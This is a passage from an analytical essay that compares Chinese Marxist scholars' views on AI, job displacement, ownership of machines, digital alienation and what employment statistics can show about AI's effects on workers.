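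Wang later moved closer to Sun's view. In *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, Wang writes that the more digital capitalism develops, the more "useless people" there will be. The phrase comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose prediction of a useless class Wang had earlier called counterfactual. Wang now also argues that AI does not buy anything, so if it replaces the workers whose wages pay for the products, production and consumption become disconnected and the economy falls into a continuous crisis.

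In the same essay Wang reserves the name "intelligent society" for a society that aims at everyone's free development, so a capitalist country can never be one, however much AI it uses. Sun applies the term to any society that is based on AI. Sun's usage is better for asking whether such a society is good, because it does not answer the question in advance.

No reply from Sun to Wang has been confirmed. Sun's 2025 article on the basic contradiction of society in the intelligent age concerns the relations of production, where Wang sees the problem, but its title does not show whether Sun had Wang in mind.

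### Who owns the machines

Yuan, Xiao and Wang all trace AI's main harms to capitalism. Yuan submitted the article in October 2020, before Sun's essay appeared, so it is not a reply to Sun. Yuan's central claim is that the mode of production, and especially ownership, determines what people use AI for. Under capitalism, when a firm automates, it dismisses workers who have nothing to sell but their labour. Yuan expects AI to displace more of them than earlier machines did, because it can do some mental work as well as physical work. Yuan argues that under socialism the same machines would give everyone more free time.

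Yuan also fears that rich people will use implants and genetic engineering to turn themselves into a superior caste. Wang lists the same techniques among the ways to enrich human nature. Sun's call for the "evolution of man himself" could lead to either result, depending on who can afford the techniques.

Sun's account leaves out ownership, since his abstract does not mention capital. If the taxi drivers owned the driverless cars, they would still receive the fares after losing their jobs. The poverty of the digital poor therefore depends heavily on who owns the machines, or at least on taxes and benefits.

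But Yuan's contrast between the two systems is partly true by definition. Yuan describes socialism as production for the benefit of the whole society, and AI will do less harm in a society that uses it for everyone's benefit. Whether China fits that description is a factual question. Yuan credits China with "incomparable" institutional advantages in avoiding the risks of AI, but gives no evidence of what has happened to Chinese workers who lost their jobs to machines.

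Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, look more closely at the work itself and, without citing Sun, also find a new kind of alienated labour. Engineers build AI systems that then belong to the firm. Workers who use AI follow its instructions and stop making their own decisions. Others lose their jobs to machines, which Marx called "dead labour" because they embody past work. People who browse or chat online in their spare time produce data for the platforms, so in a sense their working day never ends. Xiao describes similar cases, such as workers who sell displays of emotion on digital platforms and workers under constant digital surveillance.

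The point about data could repair Sun's argument. The taxi driver did not build the driverless car, but records of his journeys may have helped to train it. If so, the car that replaced him is partly his own product, owned by somebody else, which is alienation in Marx's original sense. But the idea needs limits, because if every click counts as labour, so does most modern leisure, and the word no longer distinguishes it from the weaver's work at the mill.

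Sun worries about the digital poor, who have no work, while Liu and Li worry about nearly the opposite, internet users who can never stop working. Both may be right about different people, but the two problems call for different remedies. Someone without work needs an income and something worth doing, while someone whose leisure produces data for a platform needs a share of the proceeds or a way to opt out.

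Liu and Li put some hope in open-source software, such as the code released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, because one firm cannot easily monopolise it. They doubt it will be enough, since large firms have the data, computing power and money to absorb what others share. Their main remedy is Chinese socialism. One of their examples is the state's programme to send data from eastern China to computing centres in the country's west, which they regard as a way of bringing AI infrastructure into the public system.

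Public infrastructure may well weaken private monopolies, but it would change little for a warehouse worker managed by an algorithm, because a state-owned warehouse can run the same algorithm. Sun's claim about domination is strongest in this case. Changing the owner can change who gets the money from AI, but the worker also needs some say over the system that manages her.

### What employment figures can settle

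Sun and Wang disagree partly about facts. Sun expects displaced people to lose their place in the economy, while Wang expects them to move into knowledge work. Employment figures are relevant to this dispute but cannot settle it.

If companies report many layoffs because of AI, that supports Sun's claim that intelligent systems are replacing human work, but it does not show that absolute unemployment, the prospect Wang dismissed, is coming. Low unemployment today would not rule it out either, because such figures are weak evidence about the future effects of a technology that is changing this fast.

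A count of such layoffs could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales, or too low, because a firm that stops hiring graduates lays nobody off. New jobs building data centres would not simply cancel the losses, because a dismissed graphic designer cannot easily become an electrician, and much of the work ends when the data centres are finished. Figures from one capitalist country also cannot show whether socialism would do better.

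Even perfectly accurate employment figures would leave out much of what Sun means by alienation. The designer might find a job in a warehouse where a program assigns her each shelf to walk to and sets how many seconds she has to get there. She would count as employed, but her situation would resemble the weaver's.
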